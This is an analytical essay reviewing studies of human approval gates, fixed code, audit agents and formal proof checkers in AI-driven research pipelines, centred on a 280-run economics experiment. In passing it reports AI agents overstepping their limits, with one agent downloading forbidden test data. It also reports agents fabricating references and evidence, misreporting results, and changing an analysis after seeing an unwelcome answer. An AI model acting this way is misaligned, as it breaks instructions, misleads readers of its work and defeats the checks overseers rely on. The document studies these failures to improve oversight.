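Adding a person to an AI system does not reliably combine the strengths of both. *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI* (Sankaran and Banerjee, 2026) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with important differences between tasks.

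This is a demanding comparison, and a gate that fails it can still be useful. Suppose an expert working alone would judge 90% of research designs correctly, an agent 70%, and the expert reviewing the agent's work 80%. The combination is worse than the expert but better than the agent. A pipeline's developers usually care more about the comparison with the agent, because the expert does not have time to do all the work. If the agent were right 90% of the time and the expert 70%, the same 80% would mean the gate made the decisions less accurate. Gates therefore belong at decisions where the person knows something the agents do not.

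Later work suggests that how people use AI matters too. Sankaran and Banerjee describe a 2026 field experiment by Alex Farach and colleagues with 388 employees of the retailer Gap. Some worked in pairs, discussed a task aloud and then had an AI assistant draft a document from the transcript. Their documents scored about 5 points lower on a 22-point scale, and they were less likely to finish one. Differences in session times and dropout rates make the cause uncertain, but the result suggests that a structured procedure can make collaboration worse.

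In Sankaran and Banerjee's own study, twelve applied AI researchers worked in three teams and had 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper with AI tools of their choice. Observers recorded 33 interactions with the tools and noted what the team did with each output.

| What happened to the output | Interactions |
|---|---|
| Accepted as it was | 1 |
| Modified | 5 |
| Rejected | 0 |
| No decision recorded | 27 |

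The 27 blanks do not prove that nobody checked those outputs, since people may have decided privately or the observers may have been too busy to keep up. The researchers' own comments are clearer evidence. All three teams said they lacked time to absorb what the tools produced, and two admitted that they had pressed on instead of checking it. One team stopped using AI to design its experiment.

The study had no comparison group without AI, and nobody scored the papers, so it cannot show that the tools made the research worse. The paper suggests checkpoints where a team evaluates AI output together, and limits on how much unreviewed output can accumulate. A binding gate would prevent blanks in the record, because the pipeline could not continue until somebody entered a decision, but it could not ensure that the person had read the work first.

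### Helping reviewers find errors

Helping the person search the record of the run can make a gate more effective. DiscoveryAgent saves every query, result and version of the code at each step. A scientist can then question an audit agent, which has access to the whole record but took no part in the research.

Queen and colleagues tested this with eight people. The researchers took a paper generated from an earlier run and inserted errors that contradicted the code or the logs. All eight participants had the paper and the code, and four also had the saved record and an audit agent. Each person had an hour to find errors.

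| | Paper and code | With record and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Inserted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Reported problems that matched an inserted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The difference is large, but the groups were tiny. The second group also had more material, so the test does not show how much of the difference came from the agent and how much from the record. The other 19 problems the agent reported did not match an inserted error. Some may have been real faults in the paper, but a researcher at a gate would have to spend time ruling out any that were false alarms.

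People still had to judge the audit agent's findings. It reported a numerical inconsistency to one participant, who pointed to a figure that contradicted the claim. The agent then identified its mistake, a confusion of two quantities, and withdrew the claim.

Another experiment suggests that an auditor needs the record to find errors reliably. Queen and colleagues falsified 25 of 50 claims from a DiscoveryAgent run and asked an auditor based on GPT-5.6-Sol to find them without human help. The auditor's F1 score was 0.965 with the record and 0.268 with only the report. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that are correct, and its maximum is 1.

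The organisation of the record also mattered. Auditors did less well with records from two other research systems, where the evidence was present but scattered. In one case, a report gave a dataset's coverage as 58.7% when the correct figure was 44.3%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the relevant summary referred them to another file for the correct figure instead of stating it.

All of these errors contradicted the record, so they are easier to settle than a dispute about identification. An audit agent can find the failed pre-trend test in the insurance study, but the researcher still has to decide whether it rules out publication.

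A complete record can also reduce the work lost to a late refusal. During DiscoveryAgent's autonomous run on proteins, an audit agent found that the system had downloaded test data despite instructions not to, and identified the round in which it happened. The researchers restored the project to its state at the end of round 5, blocked the relevant web addresses and resumed from there.

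## The 280-run experiment that tested both fixes together

Most of the evidence on human gates comes from trials with one run per condition or a handful of participants. Zhu and colleagues tested fixed code and human gates together in a much larger experiment. They compared the current version of HLER with an unconstrained version of the same pipeline and found critical failures in 16% of HLER's runs and 72% of the unconstrained ones. That gap is too wide to plausibly be due to chance. How much of it reflects better research is less clear, because every flawed study that a person stopped counted in HLER's favor, and nobody could stop a study in the unconstrained version.

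### Two versions of one pipeline

The main experiment had 200 runs. Each version ran 25 times on each of four datasets: UK Biobank, the China Health and Nutrition Survey, the historical population registers from Liaoning, and the China Health and Retirement Longitudinal Study (CHARLS), a survey of adults aged 45 and over. In another 80 runs, the researchers switched the two fixes on and off separately. All 280 runs used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers set the design, the main hypotheses and the grading rules before collecting any data.

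In both versions, the agents that proposed questions, criticised designs, drafted papers and reviewed them had identical prompts. The versions differed in four ways:

| | HLER | Unconstrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation and estimation | Fixed R code | Code that the model writes during the run |
| Choice of question, design and publication | A person decides | The orchestrator moves straight on |
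| Extra language-model agents that assess work at the gates | Yes | No |
| Can a run end with a refusal to publish? | Yes | No |

Because the model and the shared prompts were the same, differences in model ability cannot explain the gap. But the headline figures combine the effects of all four differences.

Zhu and colleagues say the unconstrained version follows the operating principles of The AI Scientist and of general-purpose multi-agent frameworks, but it is still HLER with parts removed. A team trying to build the best autonomous pipeline would probably have added automatic checks, such as AutoResearchClaw's registry of results, so the 72% failure rate does not necessarily apply to other pipelines without people in them.

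The papers from a real unconstrained system seem to have similar weaknesses. In *AI当“科研搭子”，你真的放心吗？*, an article for the Chinese newspaper Guangming Daily, 苏 (2026) quotes a researcher who had looked through nearly all of the 200-odd papers that the Zurich economics project had released. The researcher found that parallel-trends tests and sensitivity analyses were often missing or present only as a formality, and thought very few of the topics deserved further work.

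### How the reviewers graded the runs

Three economists or quantitative social scientists with PhD-level training graded all 280 runs without knowing which version had produced them. They gave each run a pass or a fail on three criteria:

- Feasibility: the dataset has the necessary variables, suits the design, and contains enough observations and variation.
- Identification: the paper justifies its causal design, its assumptions are plausible, and it deals with likely confounders.
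- Consistency: the text matches the estimates, the conclusions go no further than the results, and the references and factual claims hold up.

The majority decided each criterion. If a run failed any of them, the reviewers also named its main type of failure.

To measure how well the reviewers agreed, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

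κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of outputs on which two reviewers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each passed and failed outputs at random at their usual rates. The average kappa across pairs of reviewers was 0.67 in the main experiment. If each reviewer failed half of the outputs, pₑ would be 50%, and a kappa of 0.67 would mean that two reviewers agreed on about five outputs in six.

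That is respectable for judgements about research design. This much random disagreement between reviewers would tend to hide a difference between the versions, so it cannot account for the gap. A shared bias towards one version could explain the gap, but only if the reviewers could tell the versions apart.

### What went wrong in the failed runs

Sixteen of HLER's 100 runs failed, compared with 72 of the 100 unconstrained runs. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 45 to 67 percentage points. The result also holds in a regression that controls for differences between datasets.

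| Main type of failure | HLER | Unconstrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Invented references or other fabricated content | 3 | 21 |
| Text that misstates or goes beyond the results | 3 | 18 |
| A question the data cannot answer | 4 | 17 |
| A design that cannot support a causal claim | 5 | 15 |
| Errors in data handling or code | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 16 | 72 |

HLER had 56 fewer failures, including 33 fewer cases of fabrication or misstatement but only 10 fewer weak causal designs. That is a little surprising, since a pipeline most needs an expert to judge causal designs. It is also unclear how either fix would prevent invented references. The fixed R code produces estimates, not citations. The person at the publication gate may have refused papers with fake references, or the extra agents at the gates may have spotted them. The category also includes fabricated evidence, which an agent is probably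 less likely to invent when the results already exist.

Errors in data handling or code were the main failure in only one run of each version. Zhu and colleagues take this as confirmation that deterministic components are reliable when a pipeline uses them. But the unconstrained version did not use them, so its result suggests that code written by the model was rarely the main problem either.

Coding errors may be undercounted. Each failed run was assigned only one main failure type, so a run with both a coding error and a fake reference could be counted only as a fake reference. The reviewers also graded a record of the question, the design, the results and, if the run got that far, the manuscript. Without reading the script, they would have found it hard to notice a merge that silently dropped a few hundred people. Cui and Alexander found that models often make small decisions of this kind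 in programs that run without an error.

### Counting the studies that people stopped

A run counted as a failure only if the pipeline finished or approved an output with a critical defect. If the researcher at a gate rejected a study because of a flaw, the run counted as a success. Zhu and colleagues call this failure containment.

The researchers argue that HLER exists to keep unreliable claims from being released, and that nobody should expect a publishable paper from every run. This is reasonable, since a journal also does its job when it rejects a bad paper, and people who read only finished papers are better off without the bad ones. The researchers acknowledge that many of the weaknesses found in the unconstrained runs also occurred under HLER, but the pipeline caught them earlier or documented them better.

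The rule makes the two percentages hard to compare. HLER's 16% is a share of all runs started, including those that never produced an approved paper. The unconstrained version had to finish every study it began. If it had been able to abandon a study, some of its 72 failures would presumably have become successes too.

The grades on the separate criteria show roughly how much this matters. Of HLER's 100 runs, 17 failed on feasibility, 35 on identification and 22 on consistency. At least 35 runs therefore had a defect, and as many as 74 did if no run failed on more than one criterion. Only 16 runs counted as failures, so people presumably stopped the other 19 to 58 defective runs.

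These ranges are inferred from the paper's tables, and Zhu and colleagues do not present them as results. The inference assumes that the reviewers graded the stopped studies along with the rest, and that every study stopped at a gate really had a critical defect.

| Out of 100 runs | HLER | Unconstrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a critical defect | 35 to 74 | 72 |
| Studies stopped at a gate | 19 to 58 | 0 |
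| Finished outputs | 42 to 81 | 100 |
| Finished outputs with a critical defect | 16 | 72 |
| Share of finished outputs with a defect | 20% to 38% | 72% |
| Finished outputs without a defect | 26 to 65 | 28 |

The upper end of the range for defects is unlikely, because one flaw often leads to another. A question that the data cannot answer will rarely have a credible causal design. If the three kinds of failure were unrelated, the expected number of runs with a defect would be

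100 × (1 − 0.83 × 0.65 × 0.78) ≈ 58

In that case, people stopped 42 studies, 28% of the finished outputs had a defect, and HLER produced 42 sound papers while the unconstrained version produced 28. If the failures tended to occur together, fewer runs had defects and HLER did even better.

HLER therefore looks clearly safer for readers, but the improvement is smaller than the headline suggests. Somewhere between one in five and two in five finished HLER papers had a critical defect. For somebody running the pipeline, the gain in sound papers could be anywhere from zero to large.

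At least 19 of the 56 fewer failures, about a third, came from stopping flawed studies. That share rises to three-quarters if the kinds of failure were unrelated. The rest came from runs in which the defect never arose. Both are useful, but they call for different improvements, because a pipeline that mainly stops flawed studies depends more on a vigilant person at the gate than one that avoids the flaws.

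Reporting the outcomes separately would remove most of this uncertainty. *VReAct* (2026), a small pilot study of agents that must pass checks before answering, lists correct answers, abstentions and crashes in separate columns. One of its agents answered eight of ten questions correctly and declined the other two. A second agent, which also had a planner, answered one correctly and declined nine. Neither gave a wrong answer, so counting only errors would make the two look equally good.

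### Which of the two fixes mattered more

The 80-run ablation tested every combination of the two fixes on the China Health and Nutrition Survey and CHARLS, with 20 runs for each. The figures are failure rates:

| | Human gates | No human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the model | 45% | 70% |

The failure rates with both fixes and with neither closely match those in the main experiment, where HLER failed in 18% of its runs on these two datasets and the unconstrained version failed in 68%. This agreement is reassuring because 20 runs is a small sample.

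The experiment is too small to show what each fix contributes. The full pipeline had 4 failures. Removing the gates raised that to 7 (p ≈ 0.48 by Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts), and removing the fixed code raised it to 9 (p ≈ 0.18). Only removing both, which raised it to 14, gives clear evidence of a difference (p ≈ 0.004).

Combining the cells makes better use of the data. With fixed code, 11 of 40 runs failed, compared with 23 of 40 without it (p ≈ 0.01). With human gates, 13 of 40 failed, compared with 21 of 40 without them (p ≈ 0.11). The paper's title credits human attention, but its ablation provides stronger evidence for the fixed code.

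The scoring rule also affects the results for gates more than those for fixed code. Any run with a gate could end in a refusal and count as a success, so part of the gates' apparent effect comes from how the researchers scored refusals. In the two cells without gates, where no run could end that way, fixed code cut the failure rate from 70% to 35% (p ≈ 0.06). This is probably the fairest single comparison in the experiment, although it rests on 40 runs.

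Such a large effect is puzzling because coding errors were rarely the main failure. Perhaps fixed code helps mostly in later stages. It always runs the same diagnostic tests and stores the results in the same form, which gives the drafting agent less chance to misreport them. It may also have prevented errors that the reviewers could not see but that led to visible contradictions in the text. A breakdown of the 80 runs by type of failure would help test these explanations.

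Zhu and colleagues describe the two fixes as possibly complementary, meaning that each works better in the presence of the other. Removing both raised the failure rate by 50 points, more than the 15 and 25 points from removing each one alone. But the same four numbers look different from the other direction:

| Fix added | Reduction when the other fix is absent | Reduction when the other fix is present |
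|---|---|---|
| Human gates | 25 points | 15 points |
| Fixed code | 35 points | 25 points |

Measured in percentage points, the two fixes partly substitute for each other, because each removes fewer failures when the other is already in place. This makes sense if both catch some of the same problems, such as a paper whose text contradicts its estimates.

The choice of scale also matters. Proportionally, gates removed 36% of the failures without fixed code and 43% with it, which is weak evidence that each fix makes the other more effective.

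The interaction, which is the difference between the two columns, is 10 points, with a standard error of about 21. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −30 to +50 points, so strong complementarity and strong substitution are both still possible. Reliably detecting a true interaction of 10 points would require about 660 runs for each combination instead of 20. Zhu and colleagues call the pattern exploratory.

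The human gates in HLER also came with their own language-model approval agents. The unconstrained version did not run these agents, even in the background, or replace them with automatic approval, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a person's judgement from that of an extra round of automated criticism. *VReAct* reports a similar confound. Its verified agents had both verification gates and guards against repeating the same action, and a guard alone could plausibly have stopped the endless loops that made the plain agent fail.

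A version of HLER whose approval agents could end a run on their own would separate the two. It would also give an autonomous pipeline the same chance to abandon a bad study.

### Familiar and unfamiliar data

HLER had fewer failures on all four datasets, and the difference was statistically significant on each:

| Dataset | Contents | HLER | Unconstrained version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
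| UK Biobank | Health, genetic and lifestyle data on about 500,000 people | 12% | 64% | 52 points |
| China Health and Nutrition Survey | Repeated interviews with about 30,000 people since 1989 | 16% | 72% | 56 points |
| CHARLS | Survey of about 20,000 Chinese adults aged 45 and over | 20% | 64% | 44 points |
| Liaoning registers | Population records from about 1749 to 1909 | 16% | 88% | 72 points |

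The gap in failure rates between HLER and the unconstrained version was largest on the Liaoning registers, which have unusual conventions and appear in few published studies. This fits the researchers' prediction that gates help most with unfamiliar data. HLER's failure rate hardly varied between datasets, so the larger gap comes almost entirely from the unconstrained version doing worse on the registers.

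The other three datasets fit the prediction less well. UK Biobank is presumably the most familiar of the four, but CHARLS had the smallest gap. The pattern disappears when the gap is measured as a percentage. HLER had 81% fewer failures than the unconstrained version on UK Biobank and 82% fewer on the Liaoning registers.

With 25 runs per cell, the differences between datasets are also uncertain. The gap on the registers exceeds the average gap on the other three datasets by 21 points, with a standard error of about 12. Differences other than familiarity could also explain the result, since a population register compiled for an imperial administration records different things from a modern health survey and may offer fewer chances to study cause and effect. Zhu and colleagues did not measure the model's familiarity with any dataset directly, and they describe the result as suggestive.

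### A study of blood samples that may not exist

Zhu and colleagues illustrate containment with HLER's study of rural health insurance and inflammation, which the researcher refused to publish because it had failed its pre-trend test. They consider the run a success because it shows that a pipeline can stop a false claim even when its automated reviewers miss part of the problem at first.

A more basic flaw may be that the study had no outcome data from before 2006, which an event study of an insurance scheme introduced that year needs. The outcome was C-reactive protein, which the China Health and Nutrition Survey's *biomarker data* page lists among the blood measures from 2009. *Markers of Iron Status Are Associated with Risk of Hyperuricemia*, a medical study based on the same samples, notes that the survey first collected fasting blood that year. *Association of Serum Magnesium with Insulin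 Resistance and Type 2 Diabetes* gives the later rounds of blood collection as 2015 and 2018.

The survey therefore seems to have no measurements of the protein from before the scheme, so there would have been no earlier trend to test. The copy of the survey that Zhu and Wang used for the first version of HLER ended in 2011. If the later experiment used the same copy, it had only one wave of blood data. A regression with a separate constant for each person cannot estimate an effect from a single measurement per person.

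The published account is too brief to tell where the earlier values came from. The agents may, for example, have picked the wrong variable, filled in the missing waves, or defined the periods before the scheme by something other than the survey year.

The researcher was right to refuse the paper either way. But if the blood measurements did not exist, the question was infeasible and should have failed at the first gate, where its objective blood measure counted in its favour. The fixed code would then have run a formally correct test on meaningless input. The automated critics and the person at the three gates would have missed that the data did not exist, even after repeated reviews of whether the trends were parallel.

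A feasibility check could catch this kind of error with little effort if it confirmed that the outcome has recorded values in each wave the design needs, not only that a variable with the right name exists.

### A better method for the wrong problem

The second case, on insurance for urban employees and older people's use of outpatient care, shows the limits of a sophisticated method. HLER used double machine learning on the CHARLS data, along with a constant for each person. The method uses a flexible model, here a random forest (a combination of many decision trees), to predict both a person's insurance status and their outpatient spending from the other variables. It then relates what is left over:

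θ = Σ(Dᵢ − D̂ᵢ)(Yᵢ − Ŷᵢ) / Σ(Dᵢ − D̂ᵢ)²

D indicates whether observation i has the insurance, Y is spending, and D̂ and Ŷ are the predictions. If age affects both insurance and spending in a complicated way, the forest can learn the pattern and remove it, so θ reflects only the remaining association.

This works only for influences that are recorded in the data. Suppose a woman's health suddenly gets worse, so she retires, joins the scheme and visits the clinic more often. If the survey doesn't capture the change in her health, neither prediction can account for it. Its effect stays in both leftovers, and θ includes her extra visits as if the insurance had caused them. A better forest would not help. The constant for each person would not help either, because her health changed during the study.

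HLER's later drafts dropped the causal claim, described the association as only marginally significant, and made much weaker policy recommendations. Zhu and colleagues present the revision as an example of the pipeline exposing a weakness.

It is unclear how the grading rules apply to such a paper. A design fails on identification if it relies on correlations that cannot support a causal interpretation. Read literally, that rule fails an honest descriptive study as well as one that makes a false causal claim. The account of this case does not include a score. Some of the 35 identification failures could be honest descriptive studies, which would make the defects in HLER's runs less serious than the count suggests. The same could be true of some failures in the unconstrained version.

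### Who stood at the gates

The paper calls the person at the gates the principal investigator but does not identify them. When describing the first version, Zhu and Wang use the same term for the researcher who operates the system, and say that this researcher chose one question in every run. 苏 reports that Chen Zhu built the system herself, keeps human judgement at its key points, and considers it essential to rerun the R code on the original data.

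One or more of the researchers therefore probably made the decisions. They knew the pipeline's usual mistakes and the hypothesis under test, and they had good reason to pay attention. An economist using HLER for the first time, or one with a deadline and a hundred drafts to review, might stop fewer flawed studies. The workload in the experiment was also heavy, since the 100 HLER runs and the 40 ablation runs with gates could have required up to 420 decisions.

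Ding and colleagues criticise research pipelines that claim to have a "human in the loop" without specifying what that person checks, what they can see, or how often they are right. HLER specifies the first two, but the results give only a rough idea of the third. On the same assumptions as before, the gates stopped between 54% and 78% of the studies with a critical defect. The figures don't show how many sound studies the gates also stopped, and a gate that refused every study would get a perfect score under the experiment's rule.

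Researchers could measure accuracy by giving several outside economists the same set of designs, some with known flaws, and comparing their decisions. Better records, such as the gate reports and logged overrides that Zhu and colleagues keep in pAI-Econ-claude, would also help because an auditor could use them to check whether an override was justified.

### Whether the reviewers could tell the versions apart

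The paper says that the reviewers were blind to which version had produced each run, but the records may have revealed it. Only an HLER run could end with a documented decision not to publish, so any reviewer who saw such a decision would know which version they were grading. The paper does not explain whether anyone removed the gate decisions from the records first.

If reviewers could see the decisions, this could have affected their grades in two ways. A reviewer who saw that a colleague had refused a study might look harder for a defect, which would increase the number of flawed studies that HLER appeared to contain. This would not change the 16%, because refused studies could not count as failures. A reviewer who saw that a paper had passed three human gates might grade it more leniently, which would lower the 16%.

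Leniency is unlikely to explain most of a 56-point gap, especially for fake references, which a reviewer can look up. It could matter more for identification, where experts often disagree. A simple remedy would be to give reviewers only the finished manuscripts and results from both versions and have a separate group grade the refused studies.

### Newer models and independent tests

All the results come from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced with stronger models. Zhu and colleagues expect the general pattern to hold for other models, though the exact rates may differ, but they did not test any. Some failures would probably decline more than others as models improve. Fabrication and misstated results, the main problem in 39 of the 72 failed unconstrained runs, should become less common. But in Lee and colleagues' newer benchmark, most submissions still reported numbers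 that contradicted the agents' own records.

A better model might also spot more weak designs, but it cannot add a comparison group that is missing from the data. It would take a new experiment to find out whether stronger models would narrow the gap between the two versions or leave fewer but subtler errors for HLER's gates to catch.

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment or published a response to it. The economics index IDEAS listed no work citing Zhu and colleagues' paper in June 2026, shortly after its release as a Cambridge working paper. The nearest follow-up is the same researchers' small test of pAI-Econ-claude, which does not cover data analysis.

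Other researchers could repeat the test, because the team has released its code, prompts and grading rules. At HLER's usual price, 280 runs would cost between $224 and $420 in model fees. Expert labour would be the larger expense, with up to 420 gate decisions and, if three reviewers grade every run, 840 assessments.

Regrading the original runs would take less work, but the public repository has only a curated selection of HLER's papers, and the released run logs are only examples. With the complete records, including every gate decision, outside economists could count the stopped studies directly and check how many should have been stopped.

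## Where pipelines succeed without human gates

Agents have achieved some of their best results without anyone approving the intermediate steps. In 2026, they solved a famous open problem about fluids, wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and carried out whole analyses of particle-collision data. These cases are the strongest argument that constraints matter less than the 280-run experiment suggests. In most of them, something other than a person could reject a wrong answer.

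### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute set in 2000, is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a group of about 10,000 agents proved in about 88 hours that it can. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

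People did steer the work. They chose the problems, gave different versions to different groups of agents, and moved agents to Navier–Stokes after a smaller team of agents had solved a related problem. They also used a coding agent to collect the most useful ideas from each group for the others. But no step had to wait for a person to approve the mathematics. That would hardly have been practical, because the agents sent 2.7 million messages about the problem, more than eight a second over 88 hours.

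### How a proof checker does the work of a gate

A proof in Lean spells out every step, and a small program called the kernel checks that each one follows from the axioms, definitions and theorems already proved. If one step fails, Lean rejects the proof, however persuasive it sounds. The check is binding, as a human gate should be, and it takes little enough compute to run on every proof.

Fermat's Last Theorem shows why that matters. It states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, dozens of Claude agents turned a simplified version of Wiles's argument into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. The finished proof relies on about 29,500 intermediate theorems. If each had a 99.99% chance of being right, and errors were independent, the chance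 that all of them were right would be

0.9999^29,500 ≈ 0.05

Small failure rates add up in the same way across the stages of a research pipeline, but not when the kernel checks every theorem.

The kernel also makes weak agent reviewers much less dangerous. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, describes agents checking one another's statements before any agent tried to prove them. On the last day, one agent reported that it had passed a false statement. Another agent had found a counterexample by computing a case the first had only argued about. A false statement in Lean has no valid proof, so the worst result would have been time wasted looking for one. In a pipeline for survey data, a mistake the reviewer misses can end up in the paper.

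The only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal, though they occasionally commented on priorities. The agents still needed structure. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together well. The agents succeeded after the team moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that maintains a graph of the statements and shows which still need proofs.

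Prove2Me checks each theorem separately and assumes that the statements the theorem relies on are true. Theorem A could rely on B while B relies on A, and both would pass. The team therefore rechecked the whole tree outside the platform, including for loops.

The run is better evidence that pipelines can check proofs than that they can discover them, since Wiles had already supplied the ideas. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a grant to formalise the same theorem, makes this point in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. The Navier–Stokes proof is the stronger example of new research.

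### What the checker leaves to people

Lean can establish that a proof is valid, but a person has to decide whether the formal statement expresses what mathematicians meant. This is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem because the statement is one line about whole numbers, and a program confirmed that it matches the version in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs. Nobody needs to read the other 13 million lines to trust the result, because a badly chosen definition inside the proof cannot change the statement's meaning.

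The Navier–Stokes problem is harder to translate. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* gives formal versions of the official problem, and its notes explain several choices. For instance, the problem starts at time zero, so the translator has to define a rate of change at an instant with no earlier moment. Members of the Lean community (2025) have discussed publishing an agreed formal target for each open problem, while warning that the target could be wrong.

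Even a faithful translation may not answer the question people care about. The official problem has four versions, and *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* accepts a proof of any one of them as a solution. OpenAI's agents proved the two that allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* identifies that force as the central issue, because the proofs don't settle whether a fluid can break down without one.

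The software around the kernel can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a nonsense proof that Lean marked as correct. The bug was in a function that extracts part of a text string. For one extreme input, the function's logical definition gave an empty string, while the compiled version returned the whole string. The proof used these two results to derive a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved.

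The kernel itself was sound. The trick needed a command that tells Lean to trust compiled code, and that command adds an extra axiom, which users can see when they list what the proof depends on. Anthropic's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it does not use this trick. The security firm found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code, which suggests that agents could find such loopholes too. A pipeline that relies on Lean should therefore fix the permitted axioms in advance.

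### Why physics is harder to check

When a computer simulation tests a physical theory, a surprising result may come from the physics or from an error in the simulation. *Counterexample-driven autonomous research with application to excess radiated energy in a Z-pinch* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) describes a system in which one agent reviewer must approve the numerical method before another judges the scientific claim. If a claim fails, the agents can propose a new one, but they must record its predictions before running the tests used to judge it.

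In the main study, a person proposed that a process called magnetic reconnection explains at most 10% of the extra energy that a collapsing column of plasma radiates. Heating from electrical resistance came to 12.74% of the extra energy, which is above that limit, but the system left the question unresolved because the figure included heating unrelated to reconnection. The number was probably accurate enough, but no checker like Lean's kernel can detect that it measured the wrong quantity.

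### Particle physics with one human gate

In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 a short description of a measurement and the location of the data. The agents planned the analysis, wrote the code, estimated the uncertainties and drafted the report. They completed five analyses of data from ALEPH, a detector at a former CERN collider, and one of data from CMS, a detector at the Large Hadron Collider.

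The pipeline required human approval at one point. The agents first developed each analysis without the real data in the region where the signal should appear, then tested it on a random 10% of that data. The pipeline then stopped until a person approved the analysis, requested changes or ended the run. The agents could analyse all the data only after approval.

This pipeline was heavily constrained. Its agent reviewers could block progress, and the agents had to fix every serious problem before moving on. A validator program also checked for impossible results, such as negative event counts, and the agent that settled disputes between reviewers could not downgrade the validator's warnings.

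Moreno and colleagues compared nine of the agents' numbers with published values. The comparison uses a quantity called the pull:

pull = (x − r) / √(σₓ² + σᵣ²)

Here x is the agents' result, r is the published one, and the two σ values are their uncertainties. Eight of the nine pulls were between −2 and 2. The width of the Z boson, a measure of how quickly the particle decays, came out 3.4 standard errors too low. In their report, the agents traced this to an imperfect correction for events lost at some collision energies.

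A small pull can also result from a very uncertain measurement. The agents measured the strength of a Higgs boson signal as 1.20 ± 1.13, compared with a published 1.01 ± 0.41. The difference of 0.19, divided by the combined uncertainty of 1.20, gives a pull of about 0.16. With uncertainties this large, any result from about −1.4 to 3.4 would have had a pull within 2, including zero, which would mean no Higgs signal.

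The same analysis shows a weakness in where the gate was placed. The first fit to the full data gave a signal strength of 0.34. The agents then changed how they estimated the main background, and the result moved to 1.20, close to the 1 that theory predicts. The new method was probably better, because it measured the background in the data instead of assuming a value with a 35% margin. Still, the agents made the change after seeing an answer that looked low. Blinding is meant to prevent such changes, but it works only if the pipeline freezes the analysis once a person has approved it.

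Most of the measurements also had published answers, and for the ALEPH data the agents could search the earlier literature. Agreement with a known value is weaker evidence than agreement with a hidden one. One ALEPH analysis, however, measured the pattern in which jets of particles split, which nobody had measured before in this kind of collision. The agent reviewers caught a draft that overstated its conclusion and forced a revision. Moreno and colleagues present the result as a candidate for others to verify, because there is no earlier measurement to compare it with.

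### One agent and a hundred experiments

Machine-learning research has a simpler check, which is whether a change to a model raises its score. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) asked a single agent to improve an unusual image classifier. The agent proposed one change at a time, wrote the code, ran the experiment, and kept the change only if accuracy improved. It tested about 100 ideas in ten weeks.

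On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, accuracy rose from 69.67% to 96.59%. The first change the agent kept produced about 80% of this gain. Later the agent got stuck, and only 6 of 29 consecutive ideas helped, by an average of 0.17 percentage points each.

The agent got out of this rut only after people gave it access to research papers, encouraged it to change the code and asked it to base its ideas on earlier work. The share of its ideas that changed the model's code rose from 5% to 76%, and accuracy began to improve again. Because people made these three changes together, the study cannot show which one helped.

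Safdar and Saadeldin list nine human interventions and describe them all as strategic. That is mostly fair, but one intervention included five suggested research directions, and the agent tried versions of all five. People therefore influenced the ideas, even though they approved none of the individual experiments.

In the last phase, which used the much larger ImageNet dataset, 18 ideas raised accuracy only from 77.65% to 77.91%. The agent repeatedly wrote that it should try a fundamentally different approach, then proposed another small variation. It had also never suggested repeating experiments with different random seeds. Unlike the 27-point gain on the smaller images, a gain of 0.26 points after 18 attempts could be partly luck.

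### Papers with no outside check

The Autonomous Policy Evaluation project, at the University of Zurich's Social Catalyst Lab, comes closest to testing an unconstrained pipeline on questions like HLER's. Its papers did at least as well as journal articles in about one comparison in six, which is respectable for unsupervised work. But these comparisons do not establish that a paper's causal claim is true.

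In machine learning, results are worse when papers have to stand on their own. *MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) turned eight award-winning papers into short specifications and gave them to six autonomous research systems, including Agent Laboratory and both versions of The AI Scientist.

| Stage | Papers |
|---|---|
| Attempted | 48 |
| No output | 3 |
| Too short to review | 8 |
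| Reviewed by AI | 37 |
| Accepted by the AI reviewers | 10 |

Three human experts then reviewed each of the ten accepted papers. They reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews, and most of their ratings fell between borderline reject and reject. The AI and human scores for overall quality were weakly correlated (r = 0.29).

Even the 59% may be too low. CycleResearcher, one of the systems, writes text and runs no experiments, so any new experimental result in its papers must be invented. The experts flagged invented or unsupported claims in only 33% of their reviews of those papers. They also rated CycleResearcher's papers, which cost about 46 cents each, above the one accepted paper from AI Researcher, a system that does run experiments and costs about $18 a paper. Gaddipati and colleagues conclude that a pipeline's design matters more than its budget. It is equally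 plausible that experts who see only the manuscript cannot tell whether the experiments were run.

These systems mostly used GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are now old models, so the benchmark is weak evidence about current ones.

### Which failures better models should remove

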